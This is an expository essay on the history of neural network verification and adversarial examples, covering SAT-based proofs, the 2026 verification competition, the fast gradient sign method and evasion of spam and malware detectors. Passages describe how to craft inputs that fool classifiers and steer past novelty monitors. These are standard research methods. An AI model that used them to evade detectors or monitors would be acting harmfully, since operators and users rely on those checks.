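Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear requirement is NP-complete. Like Wurm's proof about extracted rules, theirs turns a SAT formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, and a clause with the alternatives a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. In the four-clause formula from the introduction to SAT solvers, no assignment satisfies every clause, so the sum never reaches 4.

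However, the inputs to a network can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof also has to exclude values such as 0.5. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

with ε a very small number, and required the result to be at most ε. As printed, this does not work, because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The mistake is easy to repair. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above that, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

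Verifiers, like SAT solvers, therefore have to rely on engineers' problems being easier than the worst case.

### Networks that a plain SAT solver can handle

A SAT solver can verify some networks without any arithmetic. In a binarised network, the weights and the neurons' responses are all either 1 or −1. Suppose a neuron has three such inputs, p, q and r, with weights 1, −1 and 1. Its sum is positive exactly when at least two of these statements are true: p is 1, q is −1, r is 1. If s means that the neuron outputs 1, three clauses say that s requires at least two of them:

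(not s or p or not q) and (not s or p or r) and (not s or not q or r)

Three more say that any two of them are enough:

(s or not p or q) and (s or not p or not r) and (s or q or not r)

These six clauses describe the neuron exactly, without cells or rounding. A neuron with hundreds of inputs would need far too many such clauses, but adding variables that count the true statements one at a time keeps the formula manageable. Binarised networks were the first deep networks to be translated exactly into Boolean formulas.

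The search can be hard even when the translation is exact. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, included three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tool found violations in 36 of the 45 test cases, and no tool proved any of the other nine safe. The tools that scored on these networks were general-purpose verifiers, so the result is weak evidence of what a specialised SAT encoding could do.

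### From SAT search to bound propagation

NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, was the entrant most clearly descended from the SAT-based verifiers. It assigns states to neurons, learns a clause from each conflict, and uses an abstraction of the network to check whether those states are possible.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on the adjustable linear bounds described earlier. For the small ReLU network, it can use Planet's upper line for the first neuron, 0.75x + 1.5. For the second neuron, whose response is max(0, x − 1), it can use any lower line α(x − 1) with α between 0 and 1. The output is then at most

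0.75x + 1.5 − α(x − 1)

With α = 0 or α = 1, this reaches 3 somewhere between x = −2 and x = 2. With α = 0.75, x cancels and the limit is 2.25, which is the same limit that Planet's linear program gives. Adjusting α takes only simple arithmetic, which a graphics processor can do for many subproblems at once.

When α,β-CROWN has to split the problem into cases, the β part uses each case's constraints to compute the bounds. For example, the case where the second neuron is inactive adds the constraint that x is at most 1.

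α,β-CROWN also has a counterpart to clause learning. It derives additional linear inequalities, called cutting planes, including some that it infers from the search itself. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The clause that excluded the impossible combination in the small ReLU network then becomes the inequality z₁ ≥ z₂. Written this way, the information can tighten bounds directly as well as remove cases.

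Vibecheck, the runner-up, combines many of the same techniques. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN and 2,637 for NeuralSAT.

### The reach of verifiers in 2026

The neural network verification competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

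Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become routine. When Katz and colleagues first used Reluplex on them, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although they ran on much more powerful hardware than Reluplex had.

These results for α,β-CROWN show how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty:

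| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

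On the drone network, the smallest in the table, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all the problems, and no other tool solved more than nine. On VGG16, the largest, α,β-CROWN proved every requirement. Some of those requirements allowed only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons in the same state. Tools don't need to split a neuron that cannot change state. One set of competition problems makes proofs harder by rewriting networks so that more of their neurons can be in either state, while the networks still compute the same function.

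Most of the image problems concern local robustness, so they cover only small changes to particular pictures rather than every picture a camera might take.

For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the problems' designers had removed nearly all the cases with known violations and warned that the set might not expose unsound verifiers. If ACT wrongly reported a network as safe, the other tools might not have found the violation that disproved it.

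The organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on one set of sentence classifiers. It scored nothing on that set despite solving 89 per cent of the problems. The count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples, so it does not show how often NeuralSAT declared an unsafe network safe.

SobolBox, which came twelfth, tests many well-spread inputs and reports "safe" if the output range it finds contains no violation. This resembles using Zakrzewski's grid without the Lipschitz constant. SobolBox's developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound, and the tool gave two incorrect results.

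The competition also included SAT formulas turned into ReLU networks, by much the same construction as in the NP-completeness proof. There were 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables. The organisers knew the answers beforehand, so they could catch both satisfiable formulas reported as unsatisfiable and the reverse. Four tools, including NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 formulas.

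For most problems, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the competition does not yet require a "safe" verdict to come with a checkable proof like those SAT solvers can output. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for network verifiers. They would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because a small, separate checker could confirm its verdicts without anyone having to trust AI-written code.

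The largest language models in use have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and more than a million times as many as the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly verify. The competition's language problems avoid this scale. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then uses 30 of these numbers to classify the sentence, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only this small network, over a box that contains the numbers for a set of paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

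## How the early concerns relate to adversarial examples

Most of the image problems in the 2026 verification competition concern whether a small change to a picture can alter a network's decision. Researchers took up this question after Christian Szegedy, at Google, discovered that changes too slight for a person to notice could make accurate networks misclassify pictures. They call such an altered input an adversarial example. Earlier engineers had searched for inputs that made networks fail and tried to detect unfamiliar ones. The discovery partly confirmed their fears, but it also exposed a weakness they had not described.

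### Szegedy's discovery

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that Szegedy's group was trying to understand what deep networks had learned. The group searched for the smallest change that would move a picture into another class. They expected to see a different background or an altered object, but the changes were almost invisible.

In an interview with Scale AI, Szegedy recalled discovering adversarial examples in 2011 and then setting the discovery aside for almost two years out of laziness. A paper had been planned with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on curious properties of networks, but other contributors dropped out, and adversarial examples became its main subject. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) posted the paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that December.

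For a picture x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for a change r that solved this problem:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the network's decision and every pixel has to stay within its permitted range. In practice, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error relative to class l. Kindermann and Linden had added the same kind of distance penalty to network inversion in 1990.

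The method made a network classify a series of pictures, including one of a school bus, as ostriches. In a test on handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. The 2014 lecture slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* report that adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 left it at 51 per cent.

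Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on other networks. These networks misclassified the altered pictures far more often than pictures with stronger random noise, even when the networks had a different structure or had learned from different examples. Researchers call this transfer, and it means that an attacker does not need access to the network under attack.

Szegedy and colleagues used Lipschitz constants, which Zakrzewski had used to prove output limits, to explain the instability. They bounded how much each layer could magnify a change and multiplied the bounds. The product grows quickly with depth. If each of eight layers can magnify a change fivefold, the bound for the whole network is almost 400,000. According to the slides, this explanation is unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes a network's steepest behaviour anywhere, while an adversarial example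 depends on the network's behaviour near one picture.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a logistic neuron receives the 784 pixels of a small image, and each of its weights is either 0.05 or −0.05. Its weighted sum is −2, so its response is 0.12. An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum rises by

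784 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 3.92

and the response jumps to 0.87. If each pixel had instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the sum would typically have moved by only 0.14.

With n inputs and weights of equal size, the deliberate change has √n times the effect of the random one. This factor is 28 for 784 pixels and almost 400 for a colour photograph with 150,000 values, but only about 2.4 for the six joint angles of Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm. This is one reason engineers who worked with only a few inputs were unlikely to notice the effect.

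Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x_i ← x_i + ε · sign(∂E/∂x_i)

Here E is the network's error on the correct answer, and ε is the amount by which each pixel changes. Back-propagation supplies the gradient, as it does in network inversion, but the step uses only its sign. They tested three networks. (In a maxout network, each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums.)

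| Network | Pictures | ε | Error on altered pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses a much smaller change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This change caused a network that had classified a picture as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence to classify it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

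The linear explanation also partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that causes an error in one will often cause an error in another. When the maxout network and the network without a hidden layer both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

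They then trained a network on altered digits, generating new ones throughout training, a method known as adversarial training. Its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent. However, the 17.9 per cent figure applies only to the one-step attack, and the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

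### Spam filters and malware

Security researchers had been studying deliberate attacks on learning programs for a decade. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers put stray punctuation or HTML comments inside words. People could still recognise the words on screen, but simple filters missed them.

Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied attacks on spam filters that learned from examples. These filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word in a message. An attacker could therefore start with the words with the largest weights, disguising those typical of spam and adding those typical of legitimate email. According to Biggio and Roli, a few such changes could fool a filter while leaving the message readable. By 2010 researchers had proposed spreading the weights more evenly as a defence, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

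Many hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the files. But they had designed the attack in a way that suited linear detectors. The same year, both joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, who used the classifier's gradient to attack it directly. If g(x) is the score that makes a detector call file x malicious, the attacker's problem is:

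minimise g(x), subject to the distance from x to the original file being at most d_max

The detectors counted about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because the search usually began where the network's output was flat and the gradient close to zero, and so stopped almost immediately. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the search towards regions with many legitimate files, which made the networks far easier to evade.

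They also attacked detectors without using their weights. They had the target detector label 100 files, a fifth of the number in its own training set, then trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files fooled the target only slightly less often than files made using its weights. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, a few months before Szegedy's paper, although the target and substitute were classifiers of the same type.

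Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter a decision. Biggio and colleagues allowed a fixed amount of change and looked for the most confident mistake, because an attacker who wants to succeed has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7, but the changes were easy to see.

### A limit everywhere or stability near one input

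Adversarial examples called for a different requirement from the one that NeVer and Zakrzewski's method had proved. Local robustness means that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs close to a given one:

for every z within distance d of x, the class of z is the class of x

The small network, ν(x) = σ(x+1) − σ(x−1), can be made a classifier by assigning inputs with an output above 0.4 to class A and all others to class B. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.440, which gives class A. Within d = 0.3 of this input, the lowest output is 0.408, at x = 0.8, so the class stays the same and the decision is locally robust. The decision is not robust for d = 0.4, because the output at x = 0.9 is 0.395, which gives class B.

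All these outputs lie between 0 and 0.65, so the network satisfies its output-range requirement whether or not its decision is robust. A network that always returned 0.7 would be robust but would break the upper limit on every input. Proving that a network meets one requirement therefore gives no assurance that it meets the other.

The earlier methods can prove both. Zakrzewski's constant for this network is K = 0.5, and at x = 0.5 the output is 0.040 above the threshold, so the input must move by at least 0.040/0.5 = 0.08 before the class can change. The true distance is about 0.36, so the bound is sound but loose.

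Unlike an output limit, local robustness depends on the assumption that a small change to the input leaves the correct class unchanged. If the robot-arm network predicts 0.484 metres when the limit is 0.35, it has violated the limit, whatever the correct position is. But when the small network changes class at x = 0.9, it makes a mistake only if the correct class there is still A. For pictures, researchers assume that an invisible change cannot turn a panda into a gibbon. In the power grid that Jensen and colleagues studied, however, a small change could actually make a stable state unstable.

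A network that distinguishes between classes cannot be locally robust at every input. If every input had to share its class with all its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours would have to share it too, and so on until the whole domain was in one class. Researchers therefore have to prove robustness around particular inputs, usually images from a test set.

### Accidents and opponents

Engineers in the 1990s were mainly concerned with accidental causes of failure, such as sensor faults, worn engines and gaps in the training data. For these, it makes sense to ask how likely a failure is. But a low probability of failure offers no protection against an opponent who can choose an input that makes the network fail.

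The neuron with 784 inputs shows how large the difference can be. Its sum has to rise by 2 before the response passes 0.5. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the chance of such a rise is less than one in 10⁴⁴. The neuron would easily meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, yet an attacker who knew its weights could push the response past 0.5 at the first attempt with changes of the same size. RoMA, the statistical tool that Levy and Perl proposed in 2026, also relies on random variations. Its estimates may suit an aircraft with noisy sensors, but they are of little use for assessing the risk of sabotage.

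An adversarial example would violate at least two of Kurd and Kelly's criteria for a safety case, although the criteria did not mention opponents. G2 requires the network to compute the function its designers want, and a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon does not. G5 prohibits hazardous outputs whatever the quality of the input. *Malevolent Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2019) describes an experiment in which coloured stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. A fixed bound on the output, one of the safeguards Kurd and Kelly suggested for G5, would not prevent this error, because "45 mph" is a valid output.

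It is less clear whether adversarial examples violate G3, which requires predictable and repeatable behaviour. A frozen network repeats its mistake every time it receives the same altered picture, but nobody would have predicted the mistake.

G4, on faulty inputs, would probably not apply to adversarial examples. Kurd and Kelly defined a faulty input as one outside the specified set. If a camera's specification is that every pixel must lie between 0 and 255, an adversarial example meets it. A narrower specification, such as "undoctored pictures of roads", would exclude adversarial examples, but nobody knows how to write a test for that.

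The discovery also supported one of Kurd and Kelly's objections, that combining several networks improved test results without showing what any of them computed. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points, the ensemble misclassified 91.1 per cent of digits altered to fool all twelve and 87.9 per cent of those altered to fool just one.

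### Whether a novelty monitor would have noticed

The Aston group's novelty detector flagged inputs from regions with few training examples, so it would probably have caught images unlike any in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network 10,000 images of noise, and it assigned 98.35 per cent of them to a digit with a probability above one half. An RBF network, whose neurons respond only near stored centres, did so for none of them.

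The evidence on adversarial examples is mixed. On digits altered by 0.25 per pixel, a simple RBF network was wrong 55.4 per cent of the time, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. An operator who ignored low-confidence answers would have avoided most of the mistakes.

A change of 0.25 is large, however, and moves an image well away from the training examples. In the panda picture, each pixel changed by about one step on its scale. A monitor sensitive enough to reject that picture by comparing pixels would probably also reject images with ordinary camera noise.

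An opponent can also search for inputs that the monitor will accept. In their attack on neural networks, Biggio and colleagues included an extra term that estimates the density of legitimate files from stored examples, much as a novelty detector does, and steers the attack towards the densest regions. They added the term to keep the search from stalling and did not test it against a monitor, but it would be well suited to finding inputs that a monitor accepts.

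Later monitors had similar problems. Biggio and Roli describe one for the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which recognised 28 objects. The monitor rejected a picture if the network's internal representation of it was too far from those of the training pictures. This worked against small changes but caused some extra errors on unaltered pictures. With larger changes, the representation became indistinguishable from that of the wrong object, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object.

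Another method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, gives each decision a credibility score by checking whether every layer of the network associates the input with the same class. Communications of the ACM reported that researchers at Berkeley had developed attacks on it, and that the method gave some correct answers unusually low scores.

### Continuity or rediscovery

There is a good case that work on adversarial examples continued these early concerns. Engineers in the 1990s knew that a network with a low average error could still make a dangerous individual error. Williams had adjusted inputs by gradient descent in the 1980s, as had Linden and Kindermann. Linden also found counterexamples close to class boundaries and proposed retraining on them. Lu and colleagues produced 300 unreadable images that a network accepted as digits, and in 2014 Nguyen and colleagues found many more such images for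 much larger networks.

Adversarial training also resembles the query learning of Hwang and colleagues, who used inversion to choose new examples and asked an oracle to label them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a network requesting labels for new points, but they needed no oracle because each altered picture kept the label of the original.

Biggio and Roli similarly date the security research to 2004 and argue that people who worked on deep networks after 2014 independently rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew. They have a stake in this history because it includes their 2013 paper, but the publication dates support their account.

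The references suggest that the groups knew little of one another's work. Goodfellow and colleagues cited no work on network inversion, safety assessment or verification, and none of the papers on spam or malware. Biggio and colleagues cited the spam research but nothing on inversion or verification.

Adversarial examples were arguably a new discovery because nothing in the early work suggested that a highly accurate network could fail on inputs very close to pictures it classified correctly, or that other networks would make the same mistake. Linden's counterexamples lay near a boundary, where mistakes are unsurprising. Lu and colleagues' images did not look like digits, and their network misread about a fifth of ordinary digits. NeVer searched the whole domain of joint angles, so its failing input did not have to be close to a familiar one.

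The 2014 slides describe adversarial examples as surprising. The networks did well on new pictures from the same source, so they were not overfitted in any obvious sense. One suggestion was that they were doing exactly what their designers had asked. Training rewards good results on the training pictures, and even ten million of them leave large gaps around each one. The engineers of the 1990s would have recognised this argument, but they had expected networks to fail far from the data.

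Researchers had the computing power and techniques to find adversarial examples earlier than they did. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled even a single logistic neuron that told 3s from 7s, raising its error from 1.6 to 99 per cent, and such a model was well within reach in 1990. Szegedy's finding about accurate networks was new, but it relied on old tools. Earlier researchers had used those tools to look for other things, such as a boundary to learn or a state of the power grid to avoid.

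### The revival of verification

Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, wrote in 2018 that adversarial examples had "recently refueled" interest in rigorous verification. One early result of that interest was *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016). It cited NeVer as an early approach, so at least this paper connected the research on adversarial examples to the earlier verification work.

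Huang and colleagues defined safety for one decision at a time. The user supplies a picture, a region around it in which a person would always give the same label, and a set of permitted changes, such as scratches or different lighting. Their tool, DLV, used the SMT solver Z3 and worked through the network layer by layer:

1. Choose a region around the picture's values in the input layer or an early hidden layer.
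2. Apply the permitted changes in small steps, and check the class at each point reached.
3. If the class changes, look for a picture that produces those values. If there is one, it is an adversarial example.
4. If the class never changes, carry the region into the next layer, use finer steps there and repeat.

Huang and colleagues tried DLV on a small network that classified points in a plane. In the input layer, DLV checked a point and eight neighbours. All nine had the same class, so DLV accepted the region, although it contained points of the other class. DLV found one of those points when it searched the first hidden layer in finer steps.

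The example also shows that the method can miss whatever lies between its steps, as a grid can without Zakrzewski's Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues proved that their search is exhaustive if no change of class can go undetected within a step, but they acknowledged that checking this condition is generally intractable for a deep network. DLV's "safe" verdicts therefore depend on the steps being small enough.

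DLV ran on a laptop and handled networks as large as VGG16, with 138 million weights and biases, while NeVer's case study had three hidden neurons. Much of this progress came from checking one picture at a time instead of proving a property for every input in the domain, as NeVer did. In VGG16, DLV also varied at most 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in one layer. It found a change that made the network classify a street sign as a "bird house", and it reported another sign safe, though only against changes to the values it varied. Even with these limits, computation grew exponentially with the number of features, and Huang and colleagues called it prohibitive for larger images.

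DLV found adversarial examples for 98 per cent of 500 handwritten digits when it could vary 450 values. Of two simpler gradient-based attacks, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 97.2 per cent and needed larger changes than DLV on average, while the other succeeded on 99 per cent with smaller changes. Unlike these attacks, DLV could also report that a region contained no adversarial example, subject to the condition on its steps.

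The blog decomposition.al, which had criticised NeVer's output limits, praised local robustness as a more interesting property, but gave as a shortcoming that the method could prove only that one decision was safe, not that a classifier was robust to all changes below a certain size. It also questioned how a human observer could judge whether two sets of hidden-layer values should count as the same picture.

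Katz and colleagues instead used Reluplex to prove requirements over whole regions of a collision-avoidance system's inputs. They could do this because the system had five inputs with physical meanings. Nobody can write a comparable rule that defines all pictures of pedestrians in terms of pixels, so image verification has mostly focused on local robustness.

### Adversarial examples in 2026

By 2019, according to Communications of the ACM, adversarial training was the most resilient defence, but it could make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT attributed this to faint patterns that help networks identify objects but that tiny changes can erase or imitate. In their account, adversarial training makes a network rely less on these patterns, so it loses useful information. Another defence rebuilt each picture to remove fine noise, and it was hard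 to fool until attackers switched to larger distortions.

Adversarial examples were still an unsolved problem in 2026. In that year's verification competition, the best tool found violations in most of the problems about binarised traffic-sign networks, although these networks are unusually crude. In a fifth of the problems about ordinary networks that recognised 100 kinds of object, even the winning verifier could neither find an adversarial example near the given picture nor prove that there was none.
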